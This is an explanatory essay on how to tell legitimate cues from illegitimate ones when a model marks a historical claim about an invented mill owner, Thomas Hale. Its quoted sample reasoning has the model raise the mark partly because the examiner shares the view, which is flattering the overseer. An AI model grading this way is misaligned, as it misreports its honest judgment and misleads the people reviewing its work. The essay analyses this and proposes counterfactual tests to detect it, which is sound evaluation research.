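An essay competition uses a model to mark historical claims for accuracy, and an examiner reviews the marks. One essay claims that Thomas Hale, a mill owner, closed his mill in 1851 out of guilt over a fatal accident and not because he was losing money. Hale and the competition are invented, but the model's reasoning might look like this:

> Hale left no account of his reasons, so I can't check this claim directly. The author has written two well-reviewed books about the region, which makes a careless claim less likely. She cites a letter from that month in which Hale's sister says he could no longer bear to enter the mill. The examiner has argued in print that Hale acted out of guilt, so a high mark is likely to be well received. I give the claim 8 out of 10.

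The target is Hale's motive, and the model discloses three cues. The main views would judge them differently:

| View | Author's reputation | Sister's letter | Examiner's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues must improve prediction | Accept, with modest weight | Accept | Accept only as far as the examiner has further evidence |
| Cues must be stable | Doubtful outside the author's own field | Accept if family letters are about as reliable in other cases | Reject, because another examiner may disagree |
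| Cues must have the right causal link | Reject, or accept if an analyst approves the path through the author's care | Accept as an effect of the motive | Reject unless evidence about the motive shaped the opinion |
| Cues must measure the target | Reject as a measure of this claim | Accept as a partial measure | Reject, because it measures agreement |
| Cues must be fair | Doubtful if reputation depends on connections | Accept | Reject, because it penalises authors who disagree |

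The letter is the best cue, although someone who accepted only causes of the target would have to reject it. It is also sensitive to the truth, because Hale's sister would probably have written something else if he had closed the mill for money. The reviews of the author's earlier books would have been the same either way.

An author's reputation is harder to judge. Careful authors tend to make accurate claims and earn good reviews, so reputation is some evidence when nothing better is available. But once the model has read the letter and can assess the argument, reputation should add less. Giving it much weight would also disadvantage an unknown author who wrote the same letter.

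If the organisers scored the model by how closely its marks matched the examiner's, the predictive and stability tests would favour the examiner's opinion, the one cue that most of the views reject.

Suppose the organisers delete one cue at a time and rerun the model each time. The mark is 8 with every cue present, 7 without the author's name, 6 without the examiner's opinion and 4 without the letter. If they treated the cue with the largest effect as the most suspicious, they would discard the letter, which is the best evidence in the essay.

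A better test would change what makes the cue doubtful without changing its value as evidence. The model's stated reason for using the examiner's opinion is that a high mark will be well received. The organisers could attribute the same opinion, based on the same research, to an equally qualified historian who will never see the mark. The opinion would be equally good evidence about Hale, so the mark should stay at 8. If it falls to 6, the model was giving two points for the examiner's approval. The organisers could also vary the evidence and keep the approval constant, by telling the model in one run that the examiner has read Hale's private papers and in another that the examiner has read only the essay. A model that treats the opinion as evidence should give a higher mark in the first run.

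Nobody needs to know why Hale closed his mill to make either comparison. But the organisers must have thought of the examiner's opinion as a possible cue, and the model must believe what they tell it about who will see the mark.
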